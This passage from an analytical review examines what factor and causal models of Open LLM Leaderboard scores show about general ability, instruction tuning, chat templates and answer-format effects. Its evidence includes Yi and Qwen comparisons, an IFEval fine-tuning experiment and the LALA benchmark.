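The largest coefficient in the table is +1.82, for the effect of a chat template or instruction tuning on the IFEval factor. Its spread is about 0.18, so nearly any draw of questions would give a similar result. The corresponding effect on g is −0.22. Size appears to move g and instruction tuning a different dimension, though the labels make this separation less clean than the coefficients alone suggest.

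### What the labels refer to

The variable in the code is the leaderboard's chat template setting, although the row name suggests a kind of training. A chat template wraps a prompt in the markers that a model saw during chat training. Hugging Face's *How to submit models on the Open LLM Leaderboard* explains that submitters choose whether to test a model with its template, and that the setting switches on automatically for chat models. Instruction tuning, RLHF and DPO all fall under a single chat category there.

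The coefficient of +1.82 therefore combines the effect of the template on the test with the effect of whatever training led a submitter to use the template. The two rows for chat models also overlap heavily, so the regression can separate them only through unusual entries, such as a chat model tested without its template or a domain-specific model tested with one.

All five model types have negative coefficients on g, including models that were only pretrained (−1.19), so a negative coefficient alone does not show that post-training lowered a model's ability.

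Each label's coefficient compares models with that label to a baseline group, which Hardy and colleagues never name. The regression table lists five of the seven model types in Hugging Face's results table, so the baseline is apparently one or both of the other two, probably a small and unusual group. An entry at the zero point would be a baseline model with 1 billion parameters, no chat template and no mixture of experts. The negative coefficients mean only that the five listed types score lower on g than baseline models of the same size.

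Subtracting one row from another removes the baseline:

| | g | IFEval | MATH | MMLU-Pro | BBH | GPQA | MuSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the parameters | +1.05 | −0.08 | +0.13 | +0.52 | −0.05 | +0.07 | +0.04 |
| Chat without template, minus pretrained only | +0.14 | +0.02 | −0.31 | +0.09 | +0.01 | +0.28 | −0.18 |
| Chat with template, minus pretrained only | −0.08 | +1.84 | −0.02 | +0.17 | −0.02 | −0.38 | −1.21 |

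Chat models hardly differ from pretrained-only models on g. Without the chat template, their advantage is equivalent to having 1.36 times as many parameters, and with it, their deficit is equivalent to having 0.84 times as many. The published figures don't include the uncertainty of these differences. The chat and pretrained coefficients on g each have a spread of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 across draws, though some of that should cancel in the difference because they share a baseline. The sign of the difference is unknown, but nothing here suggests a gain or loss as large as the gain from ten times as many parameters.

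The IFEval column is more surprising because chat models tested without a template score the same as pretrained-only models, and only those tested with a template score higher. Models may learn to follow instructions inside the chat format and do so much less outside it. Alternatively, the chat models submitted without a template may be mostly weak or wrongly labelled. Only testing the same model with and without a template could distinguish between these explanations.

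In these units, the profile of a chat model with its template is nearly orthogonal to the profile of a larger model (cosine −0.08). This supports a separate dimension for post-training, although cosines depend on the units.

### A check without latent factors

Another analysis in the same study splits the variance of ordinary benchmark scores by source. Post-training would appear mainly as a difference in models' overall level if it raised or lowered all scores together, and as an interaction between type of model and benchmark if it changed scores on some benchmarks relative to others.

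| Source | Overall level | Interaction with benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Type of tuning and deployment | 1.9% | 4.9% |
| Architecture | 4.2% | 2.9% |
| Contributor | 8.6% | 3.7% |

The interaction is larger than the effect on overall level only for tuning and deployment. Some interaction would arise even with a single ability, because scores spread out more on some benchmarks than on others, but that should affect all three rows. A Bayesian version of the analysis gives overlapping 95% intervals for the two tuning figures (0% to 6% and 2% to 7%), so their order is likely but not certain. The tuning category is broader than post-training because it also includes the chat template, merging and numerical precision.

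Hardy and colleagues also compared the models' ranking by g with their leaderboard ranking. The rank correlation was 0.86, and about 90% of the models in the leaderboard's top tenth were also in the top tenth on g. But only one of the roughly 43 models in the leaderboard's top 1% was also in the top 1% on g. High leaderboard places may therefore depend heavily on abilities or test conditions specific to one or two benchmarks. Some of the difference could also come from the method, since the regression pulls each model's estimated g towards the value expected for its size and type, which would lower the rank of an unusually good small model.

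### Why these are associations

Hardy and colleagues warn against a causal reading and say the leaderboard's metadata is of unknown quality. Some of its labels are unreliable. In Hugging Face's results table, T-VisStar-v0.1 and T-VisStar-7B-v0.1, from the same contributor, have identical scores on all six benchmarks, so they are almost certainly the same model. Yet one is labelled as a chat model and the other as a domain-specific fine-tune, and both are also marked as merges. According to the submission guide, models labelled as continuously pretrained may also have trained on instruction or chat data.

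In *Re-labelling models to separate different kinds of fine-tuning*, a discussion among the leaderboard's users, a volunteer described sorting models by their creators' descriptions. A model counted as instruction-tuned if its description mentioned following instructions, and as merely fine-tuned if it did not. This method can mislabel models because it depends on what their creators chose to write. If these errors are unrelated to ability, they make differences between types look smaller than they are.

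Merges show how misleading it could be to read the regression causally. A merge combines the parameters of existing models without further training, yet merges score 0.54 higher on g than pretrained-only models of the same size. Having 3.3 times as many parameters would add the same amount. Merging takes little compute, so contributors can make many merges from the best available fine-tunes and submit only those that do well. Hugging Face's *FAQ* warns that merges can score higher on tests without always performing better in real use. All submissions are voluntary, so this kind of selection affects every type of model, and it could favour either chat or pretrained-only models.

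The regression also uses parameter count in place of pretraining compute, which the leaderboard does not record. In a mixture-of-experts model, only some of the parameters are active for each token, so the parameter count overstates the compute. That probably explains much of these models' −0.84 coefficient on g, which puts them level with ordinary models about a sixth of their size. Ordinary models of equal size can differ in compute too. The printed regression also has no term for the base model or its age, so when a chat model is built on a strong recent base, the base's strength can be counted as an effect of chat tuning.

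Chat tuning itself has also changed. These are the differences in raw leaderboard scores between the chat and base versions of Yi, a family of open models from the company 01.AI:

| Pair | IFEval | MATH | MMLU-Pro | BBH | GPQA | MuSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | +0.05 | 0.00 | +0.01 | −0.02 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Yi-34B | +0.17 | +0.01 | −0.03 | +0.01 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Yi-1.5-6B | +0.25 | +0.10 | 0.00 | +0.01 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
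| Yi-1.5-9B | +0.31 | +0.11 | +0.01 | +0.04 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | +0.32 | +0.12 | −0.01 | +0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The original Yi models, released in November 2023, gained almost nothing on MATH from chat tuning. The chat versions of Yi-1.5, released six months later, gained 10 to 12 percentage points. A single coefficient for "chat" averages over recipes as different as these. This may be why the regression shows essentially no difference on the MATH factor between pretrained-only models and chat models with a template, even though the Qwen2.5 and Yi-1.5 comparisons show large gains.

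### Does instruction tuning cost "soft reasoning"?

The template coefficient on the MuSR factor is −1.03. Hardy and colleagues suggest this may be a cognitive trade-off, in which the techniques that make models follow instructions impair the flexible reasoning MuSR's stories require.

Two other results fit this idea. First, pretrained-only and continuously pretrained models score highest on the MuSR factor (coefficients of +0.70 and +0.72), and these coefficients are more reliable, at 0.80 and 0.77. Second, the factor models tended to overestimate the association between IFEval and MuSR questions, so language models that do well on one do well on the other less often than their general ability implies.

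The −1.03 estimate is unstable. A reliability of 0.47 corresponds to a spread of about 1.09, which is larger than the coefficient. If the estimates are roughly normally distributed, the template would be associated with better MuSR performance in about one draw in six. MuSR combines three quite different tasks, so a small draw may measure something different each time. In the comparison of factor structures, scores on the MuSR factor had a median reliability of only 0.29, compared with 0.68 for IFEval and 0.85 for g.

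The text's description of a small negative relationship between the MuSR factor and model size is also inconsistent with the table, which gives +0.04 with a reliability of 0.07. The table therefore does not support the claim that scale harms soft reasoning.

The other multiple-choice benchmarks suggest a different explanation. The coefficient on the chat template is −1.03 for MuSR and −0.66 for GPQA, but −0.03 for BBH and +0.08 for MMLU-Pro. GPQA tests expert science rather than soft reasoning, but its prompt, like MuSR's, has no worked examples, while the prompts for BBH and MMLU-Pro do. When no examples show what kind of answer is wanted, a chat template may disturb the probabilities that a model gives to the answer options. That would produce this pattern without any loss of reasoning ability, though four benchmarks are too few to establish this explanation.

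The Yi pairs give little sign that chat tuning weakens soft reasoning. Tuning raised IFEval by 22 points on average and lowered MuSR by 0.8. The largest fall on MuSR was 2.5 points, and the standard error of a single score is about 1.8. The Qwen2.5 instruct models in the earlier example lost somewhat more, 2 to 4 points. A small decline on MuSR after tuning is therefore plausible, but the evidence falls well short of showing a loss of soft reasoning. A direct test would run the same tuned models with and without the template, and with and without worked examples.

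### What the orthogonal factors assume

The bifactor model assumes that every specific factor is uncorrelated with g and with the other specific factors. When the regression is added, this assumption applies to the part of each ability that model size and post-training type do not explain, so post-training can still raise one factor and lower another. Because the lack of correlation between general ability and the IFEval factor is assumed, it is not evidence that the two are unrelated.

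The assumption also limits what we can conclude from the data. Suppose chat tuning improves format compliance, which helps on both IFEval and MATH. The model has no factor shared by only these two benchmarks, so the gain must appear either in g or as two separate gains. The template row has reliable positive coefficients on both factors (+1.82 and +0.29), which could come from one cause or two.

Separating a change in g from changes in all six specific factors is difficult for another reason. If a type of model shifts g by γ₀ and a specific factor by γₖ, the log-odds of a correct answer to question j shift by

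aⱼγ₀ + cⱼγₖ.

If the ratio of a to c were the same for every question within each benchmark, lowering each γₖ in proportion could cancel any increase in γ₀, and the data would fit equally well. The analysis avoids this only because questions in the same benchmark differ in how much they depend on g relative to the specific factor. With few questions in each draw, this variation is weak evidence for small differences in g. The analysis also requires measurement invariance, since a question that becomes easier under a chat template for reasons unrelated to ability will distort both estimates.

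Hardy and colleagues used a permutation test to measure how much the benchmark labels contribute. They shuffled the questions among the six benchmarks, keeping the number in each the same, and refitted the models. If the labels were meaningless, the fit would not change.

| Model | Comparative fit index (higher is better) | RMSEA (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| One general factor | 0.760 | 0.059 |
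| Bifactor, shuffled labels | 0.797 | 0.058 |
| Bifactor, true labels | 0.843 | 0.049 |

Random groups of questions give about 45% of the bifactor model's improvement over a single factor on the comparative fit index, so a good part of that improvement comes from the model's flexibility. On RMSEA, which measures misfit with an allowance for the number of parameters, they give about 10%. The benchmark labels therefore capture something real, but a good overall fit is weak evidence that each specific factor is a distinct ability. The test pools all six benchmarks, so it can't show which factors are well supported. The reliabilities of the factor scores suggest that the IFEval and MATH factors are the best supported, while the reliabilities for BBH, GPQA, MuSR and MMLU-Pro are all below 0.3.

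Even with the true labels, questions from different benchmarks remain more strongly correlated than the statistical model allows. Hardy and colleagues show mathematically how an omitted trait, such as adherence to a required format, can cause this. If language model i has an amount z of the trait, and questions a and b depend on it with weights v_a and v_b, the trait adds v_a v_b Var(z) to the covariance between the two questions, even when they come from different benchmarks. A format skill that post-training improves would produce this kind of correlation, but so would a preference for certain answer options or a common way of misreading prompts. The leftover correlations alone are not enough to tell these causes apart.

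## A causal model linking general ability, instruction following and mathematics

Jin and colleagues analyse the same leaderboard but assume that abilities form a causal chain, whereas the bifactor model keeps its factors uncorrelated. In their model, general ability affects instruction following, which in turn affects advanced mathematics. If this model is right, post-training could raise MATH scores by improving instruction following, without raising general ability.

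### The base model as a common cause

Fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B tend to beat fine-tunes of Llama-3-8B on both IFEval and MATH because they start from a stronger base model. The base model is therefore a confounder, and pooling the two groups makes instruction following and mathematics look related even if neither affects the other. Jin and colleagues found that the base model also influences how much a model gains from fine-tuning, so subtracting the base model's scores would not remove its influence. They therefore analyse each base model's fine-tunes separately and look for what the groups share.

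A pooled PCA blends structures that differ between groups. Five of the eight most common base models share nearly the same components, and the other three do not form a second cluster. Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B are close to each other (distance 0.05), but Qwen2.5-0.5B is at least 0.28 from every other base model.

Pooling the whole leaderboard can make predictions of missing scores less accurate. Jin and colleagues hid some scores of models made from Qwen2.5-14B, then estimated them twice, once from the whole leaderboard and once from the 14B fine-tunes alone. With half the scores hidden on three of the six benchmarks, the smaller dataset gave better estimates for 19 of the 20 possible choices of those three. When IFEval, BBH and GPQA had no scores hidden, the typical error was 12.4 points with the whole leaderboard and 7.0 with the 14B fine-tunes.

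Separating the groups holds pretraining fixed, but contributors still choose their training data. Someone who wants a model that follows instructions may also add mathematics problems, and IFEval and MATH scores would then rise together without either affecting the other. Jin and colleagues raise a related worry, that contributors may pick Qwen models more often than Llama models for mathematical work.

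### Hierarchical Component Analysis

The causal model has three latent abilities:

z₁ = ω₁ε₁

z₂ = w₁₂z₁ + ω₂ε₂

z₃ = w₁₃z₁ + w₂₃z₂ + ω₃ε₃

Each ε is an independent source of variation among fine-tunes, such as a difference in training data, and directly affects only one ability. The weights w determine how much a change in one ability affects those further down the chain, and they can differ between base models. The conversion from abilities to benchmark scores, x = Gz, is the same for all base models.

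The analyst sees only x and has to work backwards. A matrix H turns scores into abilities (z = Hx), and a matrix B_k turns abilities into sources for base model k (ε = B_k z). B_k is triangular because each ability depends only on earlier ones. Together they give ε = M_k x, with M_k = B_k H. Hierarchical Component Analysis (HCA), the method Jin and colleagues devised, estimates these matrices as follows:

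1. Run independent component analysis (ICA) on each base model's fine-tunes. ICA finds three weighted sums of the scores that are as close to statistically independent as possible, and their weights form the rows of M_k. PCA asks only that its sums be uncorrelated. The stricter requirement fixes the axes, provided the sources do not follow a normal distribution.
2. Choose an order for the rows, since ICA returns them in no particular order. If the order is right, the first row of every M_k is a multiple of h₁, the first row of H. The second row mixes h₁ and h₂, and the third mixes all three.
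3. Remove from the second rows whatever lies along h₁. The residuals should point in one direction shared by all the base models, which supplies h₂. Do the same for the third rows after removing h₁ and h₂. Real residuals never line up exactly, so HCA takes the direction that fits them best.
4. Find the triangular B_k that comes closest to reproducing each M_k.
5. Repeat for every combination of orders and keep the one with the lowest inexactness. Three rows have six possible orders, so four base models give 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations.

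Inexactness measures how far the fitted sources are from being independent. Each fitted source is a mixture of the components that ICA found, with weights J. After scaling the rows of J to length one, the inexactness for a base model is

(1/3) Σ J_ij², summed over i ≠ j,

which is the average share of a fitted source that comes from the wrong components. The headline figure is the largest value among the base models.

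HCA had an inexactness of 0.04 for four of the five base models with similar components (Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B). Jin and colleagues left out the fifth, Qwen2-7B, because it fitted less well. Selecting base models by inexactness biases this value downward, and they do not compare it with the value for data that lack a causal order. Sizeable correlations can also remain when inexactness is low. According to the published covariances, the fitted sources of z₂ and z₃ correlate at about 0.39 among the Llama-3-8B fine-tunes, although they should be uncorrelated.

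### The three factors

These are the weights that turn benchmark scores into the three factors:

| | IFEval | BBH | MATH | GPQA | MuSR | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | −0.04 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| z₂ | 0.93 | −0.24 | 0.77 | −0.19 | −0.26 | −0.27 |
| z₃ | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.04 | −0.02 | −0.01 |

Jin and colleagues interpret z₁ as general ability, z₂ as instruction following and z₃ as advanced mathematical reasoning. BBH and MMLU-Pro each explain 96% of the variance in z₁. IFEval and z₁ together explain 92% of the variance in z₂, and z₃ is the MATH score itself.

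*BenchScope* (2026), a study of how much separate information benchmarks carry, supports the first two readings. Across seven subsets of the leaderboard, BBH and MMLU-Pro ranked models almost identically, with rank correlations from 0.88 to 0.97. Removing IFEval changed the estimated number of independent signals more than removing any other benchmark.

The second reading is still too simple, because z₂ weights MATH nearly as heavily as IFEval. IFEval dominates z₂ mainly because fine-tunes differ more in their IFEval scores than in their MATH scores.

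The weights of the causal model vary by base model:

| Base model | z₁ → z₂ | z₁ → z₃ | z₂ → z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2.76 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.52 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.00 | −0.20 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.70 | −0.22 | 0.54 |

General ability has a substantial effect on z₂, but most of the variation in z₂ comes from its own source. That source has a standard deviation of 16 to 24 points, compared with 4 to 7 for the sources of z₁ and z₃. If the sources are independent, 62% to 86% of the variance in z₂ does not come from z₁. So among models that share their pretraining, contributors have mostly changed something other than general ability.

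### General ability and compute

For a link between z₁ and pretraining, Jin and colleagues turned to officially released models and fitted each benchmark score Y to an S-shaped curve:

Y ≈ L/(1 + exp(−k(log C − log C₀))) + αT + b.

T is 1 for a fine-tuned model and 0 for a base model, so α is the number of points that fine-tuning adds at any given compute. A second estimate averages the difference between fine-tuned and base models over the distribution of compute. Both are in the leaderboard's rescaled points:

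| | IFEval | BBH | MATH | GPQA | MuSR | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R² of the curve | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Fine-tuning term α | +12.76 | −1.71 | +0.74 | −2.20 | +1.72 | −4.10 |
| Averaged effect | +13.94 | −0.90 | +3.66 | −2.25 | +1.59 | −4.39 |

Compute predicts scores on BBH and MMLU-Pro better than on the other benchmarks, and fine-tuned models score slightly lower on both than base models with the same compute. Jin and colleagues conclude that pretraining compute largely determines general ability and that post-training adds comparatively little, although these estimates show no gain from post-training.

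The figures have no error margins, and the two estimates for MATH differ by a factor of five, so the smaller effects deserve little weight. The effects can be read as causal only if contributors treat different base models alike, an assumption Jin and colleagues consider hard to defend. The 13-point gain on IFEval is large enough that even considerable bias from unequal treatment would not eliminate it.

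### An experiment on IFEval

Jin and colleagues also tested the chain by changing instruction following themselves. They fine-tuned four base models on IFEval's own prompts, using answers from GPT-4, for three passes through the data. Gemma-2-9B was not part of the causal model. Scores are raw proportions correct, before and after:

| Base model | IFEval | MATH | BBH | GPQA | MuSR | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
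| Llama-3-8B | 0.12 → 0.50 | 0.05 → 0.05 | 0.46 → 0.49 | 0.33 → 0.32 | 0.37 → 0.38 | 0.33 → 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.33 → 0.50 | 0.23 → 0.28 | 0.54 → 0.55 | 0.32 → 0.33 | 0.44 → 0.43 | 0.44 → 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.36 → 0.55 | 0.29 → 0.32 | 0.61 → 0.63 | 0.40 → 0.36 | 0.45 → 0.43 | 0.53 → 0.52 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.16 → 0.63 | 0.13 → 0.12 | 0.53 → 0.52 | 0.36 → 0.33 | 0.44 → 0.42 | 0.41 → 0.40 |

IFEval rose by 17 to 47 points, while BBH and MMLU-Pro moved by three points at most. No plausible amount of extra pretraining would produce that pattern. But the models were trained on the test prompts, so they may have learned those particular constraints without getting better at following new ones. Testing them on new prompts would have shown whether the improvement was general.

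Jin and colleagues also trained models on BBH, but this improved scores on the same questions only marginally. They suggest that general ability depends on pretraining compute and is hard to raise by fine-tuning. The small gain is also weak evidence that this training did not simply make the models memorize the test answers.

MATH scores rose for the two Qwen models and stayed flat for the others. Jin and colleagues take this as support for the arrow from z₂ to z₃, which is also stronger for Qwen. With 1,324 problems, the standard error of a difference between two scores is at most about 1.8 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 7B model's five-point gain but could explain the 14B model's three-point gain.

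The arrow also gives a numerical prediction to compare with the experiment. Raising z₂ by one point through its own source raises MATH by w₂₃. If the other scores don't change, the change in z₂ is 0.93 times the change in IFEval plus 0.77 times the change in MATH, so IFEval must rise by (1 − 0.77w₂₃)/0.93. For Qwen2.5-7B, both increases are 0.59 points, so MATH should gain as much as IFEval.

| Base model | Gain on IFEval | Predicted gain on MATH | Actual gain on MATH |
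|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 38 | 12 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17 | 17 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 19 | 16 | 3 |

The predictions are several times too high. One explanation is that contributors who improve instruction following usually train on mathematics as well, which the causal model counts as an effect of z₂. Another is that learning IFEval's constraints is a narrower change than the one z₂ describes.

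The instruct models' scores fit the first explanation better. Fine-tuning on IFEval brought Llama-3-8B to 0.50 on that benchmark, close to the 0.53 average of its instruct versions, but it scored 0.05 on MATH, compared with their 0.11. Fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B scored higher than its instruct versions on IFEval (0.63 against 0.57) but lower on MATH (0.12 against 0.17). Raising IFEval scores was therefore not enough to produce the instruct models' MATH scores.

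### Why did MATH rise only for Qwen?

Better format compliance would explain the difference between families without any change in reasoning. Until February 2025, the leaderboard gave credit on MATH only if the model introduced its answer with a set phrase. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that Qwen models' scores more than doubled when Hugging Face replaced that rule and rescored 3,751 models, so Qwen models had been solving many problems without getting credit. Training on short, exact answers could have recovered some of that credit, whereas Llama-3-8B, which scored 5%, probably had few correct solutions to recover. Gemma-2-9B doesn't help decide whether this explanation is right, because a proportionate gain for it would be only one to three points.

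This explanation depends on which scoring rule applied. Jin and colleagues say only that their evaluation software matched the leaderboard's scores for base models. If it used the newer rule, better formatting could have recovered less credit. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) compared base models, mostly Qwen, with versions trained by reinforcement learning and found almost no gain from formatting on written mathematics. Both versions put nearly all their answers in the box that the scoring program checked. But some of Lyu's prompts included an instruction to box the answer, so Qwen may box its answers less consistently when the prompt contains only worked examples.

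The training seems unlikely to have improved reasoning directly, because IFEval's prompts contain nothing that would teach competition mathematics. They might still have made the model work more carefully through steps it already knew.

Qwen models also improve on MATH after training that contains no information about correct answers. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones, while Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, considers the question open and lists three competing explanations: a habit of reasoning in code that training amplifies, leaked test questions, and general strength in mathematics.

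Leaked test problems could have affected the models that Jin and colleagues used. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that, given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for Llama-3.1-8B. It also found that a chat template sharply lowers the Qwen base models' scores, and that much of the apparent gain from random rewards only returns Qwen2.5-Math-7B to its score without the template. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) suggests a possible reason for the Qwen2.5-Math models, at least, which is that their pretraining may have included questions joined to their answers without a template. A Qwen "base" model may therefore have already had something like instruction tuning, in which case almost any further training would bring out existing abilities.

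Other model families can show similar effects. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the text of the problems with random tokens, kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and gave random rewards. An early OLMo 2 model still improved from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on held-out problems, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), Llama also benefited from noisy rewards on two kinds of logic puzzle. These results suggest that the effect depends on how much usable ability a base model has in reserve, and Qwen2.5 has more than Llama 3 in competition mathematics.

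*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found that random rewards help only when the training prompts are narrowly mathematical and the base model is already strong in mathematics. The IFEval experiment fits this condition badly because its prompts are not mathematical. Jin and colleagues also trained on written answers, while all these studies used reinforcement learning. Format compliance is therefore the simplest explanation of the Qwen gain, though one run per model is not enough to confirm it. Rescoring the saved answers with a program that is less strict about format would test this directly.

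### How much of the chain the data determine

HCA relies on a theorem from *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2023). Under the theorem, the data determine the causal graph if there are at least as many groups as factors, the weights vary sufficiently, and the sources are not normally distributed. The data determine each factor only up to mixing with certain earlier factors. In this chain, z₂ can include any multiple of z₁, and z₃ can include any multiples of z₁ and z₂.

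Jin and colleagues call this ambiguity benign, but it affects the central claim. Replacing z₃ with z₃ − 0.27z₂ leaves the fit unchanged and lowers every weight from z₂ to z₃ by 0.27. The weight falls to zero for Llama-3-8B and to 0.32 for Qwen2.5-7B. We can therefore tell from the data that the weight is larger for Qwen than for Llama, but its size and sign depend on the choice to align z₃ with MATH.

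That decision was close to arbitrary. Jin and colleagues matched each factor to the benchmark that, together with the earlier factors, best explained it. For z₃, IFEval and MATH did equally well, each with an R² of 1.00. The combination 0.6z₁ + z₂ − 0.84z₃ is an equally valid third factor. Its weights are 0.91 on IFEval, about −0.1 on GPQA and MuSR, and almost zero on the rest. Using it puts instruction following last in the chain.

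The mixing rules do determine how scores change when the third source varies while z₁ and z₂ stay the same. If MATH rises by 10 points and the four multiple-choice scores hold steady, IFEval has to fall by about 8 points to keep z₂ constant. This looks more like a trade-off between specialising in mathematics and following instructions than a pure gain in mathematical reasoning. In a training run in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), scores moved in the same directions. After 40 steps on worked mathematics solutions, Qwen2.5-14B's score had risen from 65.7% to 73.6% on MATH-500 and fallen from 49.0% to 35.4% on IFEval. These results come from the middle of training, so the IFEval loss may not have lasted.

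Jin and colleagues repeated the analysis without fine-tunes that scored below their base model on average, and again with Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B added. The weight from z₂ to z₃ changed as follows:

| Base model | Main analysis | Weak fine-tunes removed | Two base models added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.27 | −0.36 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.31 | −0.33 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
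| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.41 |

The paper describes the link from instruction following to mathematics as stable, based on the third column of weights. In the second column, the weight for this link is negative for both Llama models and nearly zero for Qwen2.5-14B. Inexactness also rose to 0.13 in that column, so the causal model fits good fine-tunes worse than it fits the full set. The larger weights for Qwen appear in all three columns.

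Adding the two base models changed z₁ from a factor that tracked BBH and MMLU-Pro to one that contrasted them with IFEval and MATH. Jin and colleagues point out that ICA finds both patterns in most of these groups and that HCA can pick either as the first factor with similar error. The new groups had only 65 and 94 models, which may have made the choice less reliable. Even so, the claim that general ability is the root of the chain depends on which base models are in the sample.

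The labels also carry over unevenly to other base models. The line relating z₁ to BBH has an R² of 0.97 on Llama-2-7B's fine-tunes and 0.76 on Gemma-2-9B's, but −0.20 on Qwen2.5-0.5B's, which is worse than predicting the average. The line relating z₂ to IFEval has an R² of −1.18 on Qwen2.5-0.5B's fine-tunes. The third label holds for every base model, but only because z₃ is the MATH score.

On version 1 of the leaderboard, HCA put a factor close to TruthfulQA first, then one for general reasoning, then one for school arithmetic. Among three MMLU mathematics subjects, it put college mathematics before elementary and high-school mathematics, an order Jin and colleagues find counterintuitive. HCA assumes that a chain exists and returns the order that fits best, so it would return an order for any set of benchmarks.

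## How answer format and test preparation enter benchmark scores

The Qwen models' gain on MATH after training on IFEval prompts may have come from better formatting. A benchmark score depends on both whether a model can solve the problems and whether the scoring program can read its answers. Post-training changes both, as does any practice with similar tests during pretraining.

### From a model's output to a score

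The scoring program can score a model without having it write an answer. In cloze scoring, the prompt contains only the question, and the program counts the possible answer whose text the model assigns the highest probability to as the model's choice. In multiple-choice scoring, as on BBH, the prompt lists the options with their letters, and the program counts the most probable letter. The model then has to connect each option's content with its letter. Small models often fail to do this and favour the letter A.

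When a benchmark uses generated answers, a program extracts the answer from the model's text. Under an exact-match rule, a full sentence containing the right name can fail where the bare name would pass. Base models tend to keep writing until they reach the length limit, and the extra text may contain a second answer that the program extracts by mistake. Leaving out the chat template can lower a post-trained model's score, while adding one can lower a base model's. Worked examples in the prompt show the form the answer should take, which is part of what post-training teaches.

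The wording of a prompt can change the same model's benchmark score. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches for the best prompt for a given model. It beat earlier search methods by up to 14% on six benchmarks.

Answer-extraction rules can also change how models rank. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compared two cybersecurity benchmarks that both include tasks on rating software vulnerabilities and identifying attackers. On these matching tasks, the rank correlations between the benchmarks for the same ten models were only 0.29 and 0.24. The disagreements coincided with incompatible rules for extracting and scoring answers. PC1 still explained 95% of the variance across all the tasks, so a dominant first component does not rule out a large effect of scoring rules on rankings.

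### A worked example

The earlier example of boxed answers concerned a single benchmark. To extend it to a whole battery, let f be the chance that a model gives a readable answer and p the chance that a readable answer is right. The model's score on a generated-answer benchmark is then

A = f × p.

Suppose that post-training raises f from 0.6 to 0.95 and leaves every p unchanged:

| Benchmark | p | Score before | Score after | Gain |
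|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic, written | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.665 | +0.245 |
| Factual questions, written | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.475 | +0.175 |
| Competition mathematics, written | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.285 | +0.105 |
| Science, multiple choice | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |

The model solves no more problems than before, but all three written benchmarks improve together, as they would if general ability had risen. Taking logarithms makes the resemblance exact:

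ln A = ln f + ln p.

Because ln f is the same for every written benchmark, it behaves like a latent dimension with equal loadings on all of them. Like the omitted trait Hardy and colleagues describe, it can create correlations between scores for unrelated abilities. If half the models in a sample have f = 0.6 and the other half 0.95, ln f has a variance of about 0.053. If ln p has a standard deviation of 0.3 on each of two benchmarks that test unrelated abilities, the log scores will still correlate at 0.053/(0.053 + 0.09), or about 0.37.

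In a battery of only written-answer tests, this dimension would be indistinguishable from g. The multiple-choice test helps to separate the two because its score stays flat. But multiple-choice scores can also depend on how well a model handles the format. If a model connects its knowledge to the right letter on a share f of the questions and guesses on the rest, its score is fp + (1 − f)c, where p is its accuracy on the first group and c is the chance of guessing correctly. With p = 0.55 and four options, raising f from 0.6 to 0.95 lifts the score from 0.43 to 0.535.

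The formula overstates the gain from post-training if models fail to give readable answers mainly on hard questions. Suppose 60% of answers are readable before post-training, and half of those are right. Post-training makes another 35% readable, but only a fifth of those are right. The score then rises from 0.30 to 0.37 instead of the formula's 0.475, and accuracy among readable answers falls from 50% to 39%. A tester who looked only at readable answers would wrongly conclude that the model had got worse.

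### LALA: can base models show what they know?

*The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) reports a case that fits the formula closely. LALA has 236 open-ended questions on language and literature, written by experts who also supplied ideal answers. In one run, 17 models answered reworded versions of the questions, and another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, graded the answers. Ministral 3 14B Reasoning scored 19.3%, below the Instruct version's 27.9%, but 35.5% of its responses contained no readable text. Counting only its usable answers, it scored 29.8% on the questions where it gave any, against 28.3% for Instruct on the same questions, so the output problem had put the two models in the wrong order. Multiplying 29.8% by the readable share, 0.645, gives 19.2%, almost exactly the original score.

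The gap between base and post-trained models is much larger. These are the scores on 222 questions, with human graders judging answers to the original wording:

| Family | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.7% | 40.5% |
| Ministral 3 14B (Instruct) | 2.5% | 34.9% |

The two base models came last. DeepSeek V3 Base, with 671 billion parameters, ranked below Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, which is less than a hundredth of its size. Given its size, DeepSeek V3 Base probably had much of the knowledge about language but did not respond to a bare question with the explanation that the graders wanted.

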